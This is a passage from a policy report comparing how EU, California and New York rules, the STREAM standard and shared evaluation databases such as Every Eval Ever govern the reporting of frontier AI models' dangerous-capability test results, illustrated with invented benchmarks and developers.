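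METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample Safety and Security Framework that companies can adapt. This is the company-wide policy that Commitment 1 of the chapter requires in addition to the document on each model. METR turned the Code's requirements into sections on risk assessment, safeguards, standards for evaluations, monitoring after release and staff responsibilities. Another section covers the contents and updating of Safety and Security Model Reports. The sample is available as a PDF and a Word file, and METR has placed it in the public domain.

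In another version, METR provides sample wording for risk tiers, misuse scenarios, evaluations and safeguards. A sample tier for cyber offence describes a model that can carry out attacks of a given sophistication on its own. METR notes that developers can customize this language and that the Code does not prescribe it.

If several companies adopted the wording unchanged, they would share tier definitions as well as headings, which is more than the Code achieves. However, the framework describes a company's general procedures, and a particular model's scores belong elsewhere. Copied text could also make two companies' testing look alike when it differs.

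### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must state the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Most of these are simple facts that readers can compare across models.

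Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of the results. They must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their published safety frameworks. The statute does not specify how detailed a summary should be. On a plain reading, Developer A could write that its model stayed below the company's threshold in biology, without naming LabFix or giving the score. The law accepts a system card or model card that contains the required information, so companies can keep using the documents they already publish.

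Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. They send these every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

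New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about testing than the final law, requiring large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then rewrote the act to follow California's law, including a similar transparency report for new models. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, which might eventually include a form.

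The EU and California also differ in the risks they cover. Every signatory of the EU safety chapter must assess the risks of harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A test of whether a model can shift voters' beliefs could therefore be essential under the EU chapter but optional under California's law.

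| Required item | Law or code | Public or confidential | Form prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results, with methods, scoring and elicitation | EU Code, Measure 7.3 | Confidential, to the AI Office | No |
| Random samples of inputs and outputs | EU Code, Measure 7.3 | Confidential, to the AI Office | No, but at least five per evaluation |
| Estimate of each systemic risk | EU Code, Measure 7.3 | Confidential, to the AI Office | No; words or numbers |
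| Reasons for release | EU Code, Measure 7.2 | Confidential, to the AI Office | No |
| Detailed records of evaluations and safeguards | EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Confidential, on request | No |
| Summary of risk results and safeguards | EU Code, Measure 10.2 | Public, where necessary for managing risk | No |
| Release date, languages, outputs and uses | SB 53 | Public | No |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | SB 53 | Public, with redactions | No; a model card will do |
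| Summaries of risk from internal use | SB 53 | Confidential, to the state | No |
| Transparency report on each new model | RAISE Act | Public, with redactions | No |

### Why a list, and what it costs

The safety chapter does not directly explain why it lists contents instead of fixing fields, but its recitals suggest some reasons. One is proportionality, the idea that the level of detail in documentation should match the risk, which is hard to do with a uniform form. Another is that finding the best ways to assess these models is still an "evolving challenge". Samwald and colleagues want companies to be able to find better methods, and the chapter to stay relevant as the technology changes.

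This reasoning would also explain why the Code has a form for model properties but none for evaluations. A parameter count will mean much the same in five years, but a field for LabFix scores would become useless once most models answered nearly every question correctly. The drafters were also wary of fixed measures of compliance. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and the drafters "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

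The main objection is that readers then have to make the comparisons themselves. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argued that companies have considerable discretion in how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare. It recommended a standardized format for reporting biological uplift, meaning how much better people perform with the model than without it. It also recommended that companies tie each capability threshold to a named response. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revision of the Code.

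A format for reporting uplift would settle simple but important questions, such as how to express the gain. Suppose undergraduates score 35% on LabFix without a model's help and 50% with it. One company could report an uplift of 15 percentage points and another an uplift of 43%, and both would be right. Requiring companies to report both scores and the number of participants would remove the confusion without dictating which test to use.

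The case for such a format is stronger for biology, where companies already run similar tests, than for loss of control, where there is less agreement on what to measure. In the meantime, the AI Office can make its own comparisons from the unredacted documents that signatories send it. Other readers have only the published summaries, and neither the Code nor the two state laws require those to include any scores.

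## The case for detailed reporting criteria: the STREAM standard

STREAM attempts to settle in advance how much detail a report must contain, which the EU safety chapter leaves open. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 as a list of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks like LabFix. Each criterion specifies facts that a public model report should include. McCaslin and colleagues argue that without these facts, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims about risk or help it improve its tests.

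### Righetti's checklist

The STREAM standard grew out of a critique of one OpenAI document. In 2024 OpenAI concluded that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help a novice create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat, because the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI had not finished its planned laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. For these tests to support the conclusion, each had to be clearly easier than helping a novice in a real laboratory, and the model had to have clearly failed it. Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, asked whether both conditions were met.

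On ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. OpenAI did not report how well people do. Righetti found in the benchmark's original paper that experts with internet access scored about 79%, so the model had roughly matched them. Without that comparison, readers could not tell that the test gave no reason to rule out that ability in the model.

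The second test covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. A near-final version of the model scored 69%, but OpenAI gave neither an expert score nor a sample question, and Righetti couldn't tell whether the model had failed. On the third test, which covered copying and combining pieces of DNA, the model scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%, but only the experts had specialist software. Righetti acknowledged that he could raise these points only because OpenAI had published as much as it did. Other companies published much less.

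STREAM's three lead authors each expanded this checklist separately, then merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The eight authors include Righetti, Rishi Bommasani, and staff of METR and SecureBio. Bommasani also co-wrote the transparency chapter of the EU Code.

STREAM's criteria follow four goals set before drafting. Developers should be able to meet the standard only by giving useful information. They should not have to do much more work than a rigorous evaluation already takes, or publish anything hazardous or proprietary. Different people grading the same report should usually reach the same result. The first goal explains why the criteria are so specific. For example, STREAM asks what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather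 than how the developer wrote its test.

STREAM's scope is narrow. Graders look at a single document, so a human baseline in the benchmark's original paper earns no credit unless the model report repeats it. This rule would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA. Version 1 covers only benchmarks, not uplift studies or red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful help from a model. It also grades only how a test is reported, not the quality of the test.

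### Twenty-eight criteria in six categories

| Category | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and ability each test concerns, what its results could show, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, attempts and computing limits |
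| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there were none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, likely improvements, time for review, and disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones, and most tests use only one kind. Another three apply only to tests with a human baseline, and two only to tests without one. A test with one kind of grader therefore has to meet at most 23 criteria. Multiple-choice tests are exempt from both sets of grading criteria, so they have to meet at most 20.

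Each criterion sets a minimum for partial credit and requires further details for full credit. To show the difference, the sample answers below address the criterion on ruling abilities in or out. They condense an example from McCaslin and colleagues, which uses an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates average 60%. (On LabFix, biologists with doctorates scored 60%.)

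| | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer states | Whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | Which scores would do so, why, and whether the developer chose them before or after the test |
| Sample answer | A low score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skills. | A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skills, because undergraduates average 60% and the test is probably easier than real laboratory help. We set this threshold before running the test. |
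| What a reader learns from a score of 58% | Unclear, because 58% may not count as low | The developer regards the result as strong evidence that the ability is absent |
| What a reader learns from a score of 63% | Unclear | The developer regards the result as weak evidence of the ability and has to test further |

The timing matters because a developer that had already seen a score of 58% could set the threshold at 60%. In the fuller version, the company registers the threshold with an outside body beforehand. It also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would probably not use.

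A developer gets full credit without naming a threshold if it states that the test did not contribute significantly to its safety assessment. This exception saves effort on minor tests, but it also lets a developer avoid committing to a threshold on an important one.

### Details that change the meaning of a score

A sample question would have shown Righetti what the tacit-knowledge test required of the model. To meet STREAM's minimum requirement, a developer must provide one question and its answer, with dangerous parts redacted if necessary. For full credit, the developer must also state whether the question is typical. STREAM's example conceals the pathogen and the laboratory steps but still shows that the model had to write a long technical protocol and that the question was of roughly average difficulty.

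Developers may worry that published questions will end up in training data, where future models could learn the answers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) argue in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that this risk is much smaller for one question than for a whole benchmark. Their paper applies STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025.

Two of the elicitation criteria concern the model version and its safeguards. Developer A would have to state whether it tested the release version of its model, which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get around them. For full credit, it would also have to describe how hard they tried, or explain why they did not, and disclose how much refusals affected the result, so readers would learn about the 50 LabFix questions that A's model refused.

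Refusals on this scale also occur in real tests. SecureBio compared a pre-release model with earlier ones on tests of human pathology and molecular biology. Two of the earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. They outscored the new model on the questions they did answer, so their raw scores would have made them look weaker than they were.

Testing only a version without safeguards isn't always enough, either. McCaslin and colleagues note that in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. They suggest that the extra training used to remove refusals may have harmed performance, so they recommend testing both versions.

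The third elicitation criterion covers everything else testers did to raise the score. To meet the minimum, developers describe their prompts, tools and method of sampling answers, along with any fine-tuning or software built around the model. For full credit, they also give details such as sample prompts and limits on computing time.

A related criterion is that reports include results under different test conditions. STREAM gives the example of an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when it also has a larger computing budget and is scored on the best of five attempts. In STREAM's separate example of a human baseline, experts average 62%. If both examples described the same test, the model would appear to beat the experts only under the last set of conditions.

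Developers must also give a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and for full credit the number of times they ran the test. They choose the method, which can greatly affect the result. Developer A could treat the 200 LabFix questions as a sample of all the questions it might have asked, which would put a 95% interval of about 7 points on either side of its 51%. Or it could run the same 200 questions ten times and measure how much the score varied. If the runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval would be only about 1.4 points on either side, but it wouldn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The number of runs can help readers infer which kind of uncertainty was reported, but either interval could earn full credit.

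If an AI model marked free-text answers, like those on LabFix, the developer also has to identify the model, describe its instructions, and state whether anyone checked its marks against those of human experts or another automated grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognized answers from their own family of models and marked them more generously.

For human baselines, a report meets the minimum only if it includes the number of participants, their qualifications and score, the time they had, and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also include how they were recruited, their incentives, and the uncertainty of their score. Poorly motivated participants would produce a low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

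A discussion beneath Righetti's post shows why the experts' qualifications matter. On BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 36% against an estimated 38% for experts, so it seemed to match them as it had on ProtocolQA. But BioLP-bench's creator explained that he had used graduate students for lack of money, while ProtocolQA had used scientists with doctorates. "Expert level" may therefore have meant different things on the two tests.

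In the last category, developers explain how they reached their overall conclusion about risk and what evidence would have changed it, which McCaslin and colleagues call a falsification condition. Their sample developer would raise its risk level if at least three of these five conditions were met: the model beat the experts' average on two or more benchmarks, novices improved by 30 percentage points or more with its help, testers got past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts, internal testing found a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios, or most of an expert panel called for stronger safeguards. The developer gave this list to the British and American AI institutes before testing.

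A similar list from Anthropic would have answered Mowshowitz's complaint about its CB-2 decision. Developers might object that they have to weigh the evidence as a whole and can't reduce it to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this. They want companies to publish an indicative, non-binding set of worrying results that they could later revise.

Other criteria in this category cover any serious disagreements and how long safety teams had to consider the results. STREAM notes that some past releases gave teams only a few hours or days.

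### How two different reports can earn the same total

For each criterion, a grader gives a report one point, half a point or zero. Half a point requires everything in the minimum, and one point also requires all or most of the details listed for full credit. A report that omits the number of human experts therefore scores zero on that criterion, even if it explains at length how the company recruited them. Graders apply the first five categories to each test separately and can apply the sixth once to the whole report.

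Suppose A and B each publish a report on LabFix. Both use one kind of grader and mention a human baseline, so 23 criteria apply. A fully describes its baseline of fifteen biologists, who scored 60%, but omits the model version, safeguards and elicitation. B explains all three, but all it says about its baseline is that the model outperformed human experts.

| Category | Maximum | Developer A | Developer B |
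|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Model elicitation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Model performance | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Baseline performance | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Results interpretation | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **23** | **15.5** | **15.5** |

Both reports earn about 67% of the available points. Report A makes the model look safely below expert level because it omits that the model refused a quarter of the questions. Report B states that the 66% came from a literature search and five attempts, but gives no human score for comparison.

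B could even raise its percentage by deleting the sentence about human experts. The two criteria for tests without a human baseline would then replace the three for tests that have one. B would satisfy neither of the two, but it would score 15.5 out of 22, or about 70%.

This is a good reason not to rank companies by their totals. McCaslin and colleagues set no pass mark and consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. Reed and colleagues chart a separate grade for each criterion on each test, which would make the difference between A and B obvious.

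### The template and the attestation rule

The standard comes with a three-page reporting template. Developers fill in the first part once, with their threat models, the model versions they tested, their usual elicitation and their overall conclusions. They fill in the second part for every test, describing elicitation only where it differs from the usual.

Much of the template consists of half-written sentences for the developer to complete. One asks for a choice on whether the tested version "was / was not identical to the final version" of the public model. Developers could easily leave this out of ordinary prose, but an unfinished sentence is easy to notice. STREAM standardizes the information in a report more than its layout, so developers can change the template or use their own format, and graders look for the facts wherever they appear.

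Some answers, such as a list of successful methods for getting around safeguards, could help an attacker. A developer can earn credit for these through attestation by sharing them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer then confirms in the report that it has shared them and includes the body's statement.

Developers can use this route for any information they reasonably believe would be harmful to publish, even under criteria not marked as sensitive. If a developer can demonstrate the rigour of its elicitation only through secret details, the outside body should vouch for that rigour. Reed and colleagues would apply the same approach to commercially valuable details. They want the outside body to check that the elicitation followed best practice, not just confirm that it received a document.

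The value of the statement depends on who makes it and what they checked. McCaslin and colleagues name government institutes as an example but do not specify in detail what counts as independent. Some evaluators have adopted their own rules. SecureBio, for example, follows principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and has published reports on its assessments independently of the developers. Even a trustworthy attestation would not let the public compare what two companies withheld, since only a body that had seen both sets of details could do that.

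### Burden, subjectivity and bad tests

The most practical objection is the amount of work. A report on ten tests like LabFix could require 185 answers, 18 for each test and five for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, that developers can reuse text on threat models and elicitation, and that outside evaluators can fill in the parts they know best. They also think a checklist could help companies save time and prevent mistakes when writing these reports, often under severe time pressure. They point to medicine, where researchers have long used a checklist called CONSORT to report clinical trials.

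The reply is convincing for facts that a developer already has, such as the number of questions. A human baseline is more expensive. In the paper's example, fifteen experts each earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. But developers can get full credit without running such a study if they explain why a baseline was infeasible or uninformative, give supporting details, and justify another point of comparison.

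Another objection is that graders will disagree about what counts as a "brief" description or "sufficient" detail. STREAM tried to reduce this problem by asking five people to grade two reports with a late draft and then clarifying the wording. It also breaks each criterion into a list of smaller items.

This helped but did not remove the problem. Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on STREAM, found that grading "unavoidably required some subjective judgement". Two of them graded most tests independently. All three then discussed the results, occasionally settling a disagreement by majority vote. They also invited the companies to challenge the grades. Neither paper's main text gives a statistic for how often the graders agreed, although STREAM's criteria include reporting one when a developer uses human graders.

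The detailed list also differs from the main text in one criterion, on alternative test conditions. The list calls for developers to state whether they reported the highest score they obtained and whether they checked the training data for leaked test questions. The main text requires neither. A report that omits these statements could therefore earn full credit from a grader using the main text but not from one using the detailed list.

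The most serious objection is that a well-reported test may still be a poor one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* criticizes ProtocolQA for using artificial errors inserted into public laboratory protocols. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could look up the correct version. The article also finds that many questions in WMDP, another widely used benchmark, resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. A developer could therefore report both tests perfectly and still learn little about the danger.

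McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, and they rely on outsiders to spot bad tests. For full credit, developers must explain why each test is a good measure of the threat and acknowledge its major limitations, and a sample question lets readers judge the test for themselves. Righetti's critique of OpenAI supports this approach, since he used published details to find the weaknesses, but it also shows that the approach needs readers with enough expertise and time to look.

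### Later versions and adoption

Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest when Reed and colleagues applied it in October 2025, and no later version appears to have followed. No developer appears to have publicly committed to the standard. Some companies already report details that it covers, such as the 21 experimental results in OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, but they may not have taken the idea from STREAM.

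The general approach has some official support. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, data and procedures. Its recommendations are more general than STREAM's criteria.

McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward, but no such version seems to exist. They also included preliminary advice on uplift studies, for which GovAI later called for a standard format. The advice draws on interviews with people who had run such studies. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers explain how they defined a "novice", what training participants had in using AI, which models participants could use, whether safeguards were on, and how they kept the comparison group from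 using AI at home. They did not turn these recommendations into criteria that a grader could score.

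## The case for shared data records and evaluation cards

Even if every model report met all the STREAM criteria, a reader comparing LabFix results for thirty models would have to find thirty reports, locate the passage on elicitation in each, and copy the settings into a spreadsheet. Proponents of shared data records want developers and evaluators to produce the rows of that spreadsheet themselves. Software could then gather the results, group those with matching settings, and list what is missing from the rest.

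Every Eval Ever is a public database built on this idea, with a schema that specifies what each record may contain. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the database held more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* describes a second project, which turns such records into pages for readers and counts the gaps.

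### One record of one test

Each record describes a single evaluation run in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values. The schema has five blocks. They cover the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the individual questions. A simplified record of Developer A's LabFix run might look like this:

| Block | Field | Developer A's entry |
|---|---|---|
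| Source | How the result was collected | Evaluation run |
| Source | Evaluator's relationship to the developer | First party |
| Model | Developer and name | developer-a/model-a |
| Model | Service that ran the model | Developer A's own |
| Settings | Temperature | 1.0 |
| Settings | Maximum tokens | Unknown |
| Results | Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Results | Score | 0.51 |
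| Results | Uncertainty | Standard error 0.035, 200 questions |
| Questions | Companion file | None |
| Additional details | Free text | Release version; 50 refusals counted as wrong |

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum number of tokens limits the length of its answers. Software needs the entry on the metric to interpret the score. Batzner and colleagues point out that a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test.

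The refusals are the most important fact in A's record, and none of the standard fields Batzner and colleagues describe is meant for them. A can mention them under additional details, but its record would still be valid if it didn't.

The companion file would be a better safeguard. It can store every prompt, answer and mark, so anyone who opened it would see the 50 refusals. Batzner and colleagues used such files when they reran fourteen tests from HELM, a Stanford University test suite, on three models. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text and a low score. The overall scores alone would have shown that the results differed, but not why.

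### Conversion and missing fields

Converters create these records automatically from the logs of HELM and two other common testing programs, and volunteers have added converters for leaderboards and other sources. Contributors can also enter scores from papers. An automatic check then confirms that the required fields are present and that each entry is of the right type, but it cannot verify that the evaluator ran the test properly.

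Few fields are required. If a contributor does not know a setting, the software records it as missing rather than filling in a default. With a default, two runs could appear to share a temperature of zero when neither evaluator had reported one. When two sources give different scores for the same model and test, the database keeps both. Maintainers leave accepted records unchanged and handle errors through separate corrections and retractions.

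Batzner and colleagues chose these loose rules because a strict standard would have excluded many existing results. As a result, the database has many blanks. Averaged across the 31 formats, 100% of rows name the model and 77% identify the metric, but only 30% give the sample size behind the uncertainty estimate. The service that ran the model appears in 27% of rows, and temperature and maximum tokens in 23% each. These averages weight each format equally, regardless of how many results it contains. When every row is weighted equally instead, the service is missing or marked unknown in 98% of them. Only the evaluators can supply the missing information, though the common format makes the gaps easy to count.

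### How the cards compute their four signals

Evaluation Cards combines the run records with benchmark descriptions and public catalogues of models' release dates and sizes. A language model drafts the descriptions from papers and code pages, and a program checks them for factual consistency. The software matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and traces each score to the exact part of a benchmark it came from. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to the advanced questions in one version of that test, as run by the company Artificial Analysis.

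Each card then displays four signals. Three of them concern a result *r*, meaning one model's performance on one benchmark by one metric.

The reproducibility signal checks whether the record gives the temperature and maximum tokens. For tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), it also looks for the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. If pop(*f*, *r*) is 1 when field *f* is filled in and 0 when it is blank, the signal is

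*G*(*r*) = 1 − ∏ pop(*f*, *r*)

A single blank field makes the product zero, which raises the flag. Developer A's record has no maximum number of tokens, so the software would flag it. Supplying that number would clear the flag, even if A still hadn't published its prompt. The formula also has no "not applicable" option, so if users cannot set a model's temperature, that field would count as a gap unless someone entered a value.

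The completeness signal belongs to a benchmark *b* and averages 28 fields on matters such as its goals, scoring and known limitations:

*C*(*b*) = (1/28) ∑ *s*(*f*, *b*)

Here *s* is 1 for a filled field, 0 for a blank one, and a fraction for a field with several parts. If LabFix had 20 filled fields, two half-filled ones and six blank ones, it would score 21/28, or 75%. LabFix would have the same score whichever developer ran it, so the score is not a grade for the developer's report.

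The provenance signal shows whether the developer, an outside party or both together produced the result, and whether anyone else has reported it. It also shows the risks associated with the benchmark, but it does not produce a number.

For comparability, the software takes all the reports of one result and raises a flag if

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the metric) > 0.05

It does this once for different setups and once for different reporting parties, and lists the settings that differ. Suppose an outside evaluator got past the refusals of A's model and measured 68% on LabFix. The 17-point gap from A's own 51% would trigger the flag.

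The same formula would never flag the difference between A's 51% and B's 66%, because the scores come from two different models. A reader choosing between the models would have to compare the settings in the two records, which is possible only if both developers entered their settings.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, as *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges. If two evaluators tested the same model on separate random samples of 200 questions, and its true score was about 50%, their results would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, a 3-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the threshold wouldn't flag it.

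### What the records were missing

*Evaluation Cards* applied these signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 reported results. (That is the total in the abstract; the body of the paper gives 101,955.)

| Signal | Finding |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting |
| Temperature | Missing from 93.9% |
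| Maximum tokens | Missing from 95.6% |
| Plan and limits, for agent tests only | Missing from 100% |
| Completeness | Median of 10.7% per benchmark |
| Provenance | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had only one reporting party |
| Comparability | 94 of the 181 groups in which several organizations reported the same metric (51.9%) differed by more than 5% |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

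This is good evidence that readers of the database cannot repeat most of the tests, but weaker evidence that developers kept the settings secret. When a value is blank in the database, the developer may still have published it in an appendix that nobody transcribed.

The median completeness of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, needs even more careful interpretation. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching automatic description, which supplies many of the fields. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects the two-thirds of benchmarks without a description in the system, which their creators may have documented well elsewhere.

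The finding on comparability is based on few cases. Only about 900 pairs had more than one reporting party, and 7.2% of these showed a divergence. The rate was 51.9% in the 181 groups, which include only results that several organizations reported using the same metric. Tests that several organizations choose to repeat may also be unusual.

Some divergences could come from faulty matching. In a check of 200 names of each kind, the software identified 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two benchmarks can create an apparent disagreement between evaluators who ran different tests, while splitting one benchmark into two can hide a real disagreement. Model names can also be too broad. One of the paper's examples is a 41-point gap between two scores for "Llama 3.2", a name Meta gave to models of several sizes.

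Only 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks came solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. The safety figure would probably be much higher if the database included developers' private tests of biological abilities, because outsiders cannot report scores on tests they have never seen.

The paper acknowledges that its cards leave out decisions evaluators made before the test, such as commitments on how to run it. The cards also do not show whether a score is acceptable for safety. Developer A would still have to give its 60% threshold, and the conclusion it drew from a score of 51%, in its model report.

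### Two simpler cards

Dhar and colleagues' *EvalCards* (November 2025) is a separate proposal despite its similar name, and it needs no database. Someone fills in a short card for one model, covering capability benchmarks, safety tests and outside risk assessment. *Evaluation Cards* objects that such manual forms repeat work developers have already done for their model cards, and give researchers and policymakers the same static page although they have different questions.

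*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) focuses on the evaluator. Based on a survey of 28 works, it proposes that reports record who carried out an evaluation and what access and resources they had. Every Eval Ever reduces much of this to a label. It uses "third party" both for an evaluator who had two days with the public version of a model and for one who had a month with a version that never refused.

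An evaluator's level of access to a model can determine the result, as SecureBio found when it tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. An audit card would show which variants the evaluator received. But software can't sort descriptions of access and resources as easily as temperature settings, and the planned link between Evaluation Cards and audit records does not exist yet.

### The American draft guidance

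The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted advice on the same kind of test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The practices are voluntary and cover language model and agent tests that run without human graders or participants. They come in three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

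Canada's AI safety institute describes its reporting advice as consistent with the draft. ISED recommends that evaluators give the model version, settings and system prompt, explain how they checked automated grading, disclose any ties to the developer, and report a confidence interval for almost every score. Every Eval Ever has fields for several of these items, including the confidence interval, so a developer that followed the advice would have much of what it needed for a record.

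Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. The NIST centre that wrote it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In July, NIST also published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft meant as a starting point for a formal standard.

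### Which dangerous capability evaluations fit

LabFix would fit a shared schema well because it has fixed questions, an answer key and one score. Many of the tests developers rely on to judge severe risks have a less regular structure.

| Type of evaluation | What a record could hold | What would be missing or hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark with an answer key | Score, settings, every question and answer | The developer's threshold and conclusion |
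| Confidential benchmark | Score, settings, number of questions | The questions and answers |
| Agent test, such as a simulated cyberattack | Success rate, tools, cost, log of actions | Plans and limits, which evaluators have so far left out |
| Red-teaming | Number of successful attacks | The testers' skill, effort and choice of attacks |
| Uplift study with human participants | Scores with and without the model | Who took part, their training, what the comparison group could use |

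Confidential benchmarks can also use a shared record, since the file of questions and answers is optional. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and reported that the best answered roughly 67% correctly. It keeps the questions private so that models cannot train on them. A record could include the 67% score and the settings used to obtain it, but without the file of questions and answers, outsiders could not check for refusals or blank answers. For such data, ISED suggests describing how the questions were made and checked, perhaps with a few artificial examples.

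Agent tests are also harder to record in Every Eval Ever. The companion file can store an agent's whole sequence of actions, and the main record can describe its tools and the isolated computer environment it worked in, but the format is strongest on tests of a single model that works with text. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* of one version of the schema, a reviewer asked about systems that pass work between several models, and the reply was that support would come later.

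Red-teaming results are even harder to standardize. Suppose one team breaks a model's safeguards in 3 of 50 attempts, and another team breaks a second model's safeguards in 30 of 50. A template could record both success rates, but the second team may have been more skilled, or may have spent most of its attempts repeating an attack that had already worked. Publishing the details needed to explain the difference could also help attackers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which offers guidance from an international network of government institutes, leaves out red-teaming, including the kinds that evaluators can automate.

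Uplift studies compare groups of people, so a schema whose unit is a single model's run doesn't suit them. A separate schema for human studies could have fields for the details covered in STREAM's advice on such studies, such as the participants' training. The American centre is also treating the subject separately. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, asked for comments on a new draft about it.

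### Whether frontier developers take part

The database accepts records from anyone, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* invites both developers and outside evaluators to submit them. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other frontier developer has submitted its own records.

The "first party" label identifies who ran the test, so it does not show who entered the result. Of the 213 results for GPT-5 in the *Evaluation Cards* collection, 27 have this label, but a volunteer could have copied them from OpenAI's published tables. The developers' half of the 180 paired results includes no settings, which also suggests copying, since a log converted directly from a testing program would normally include at least some.

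Other companies do contribute. One record in *Evaluation Cards* comes from Writer, a business software company, which tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on a set of difficult science questions. Frontier developers could export many of their benchmark results in the same way with little effort, because the converters already exist. But Batzner and colleagues expect that even developers who take part may withhold settings for proprietary models.

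## The case for tiered disclosure and developer discretion

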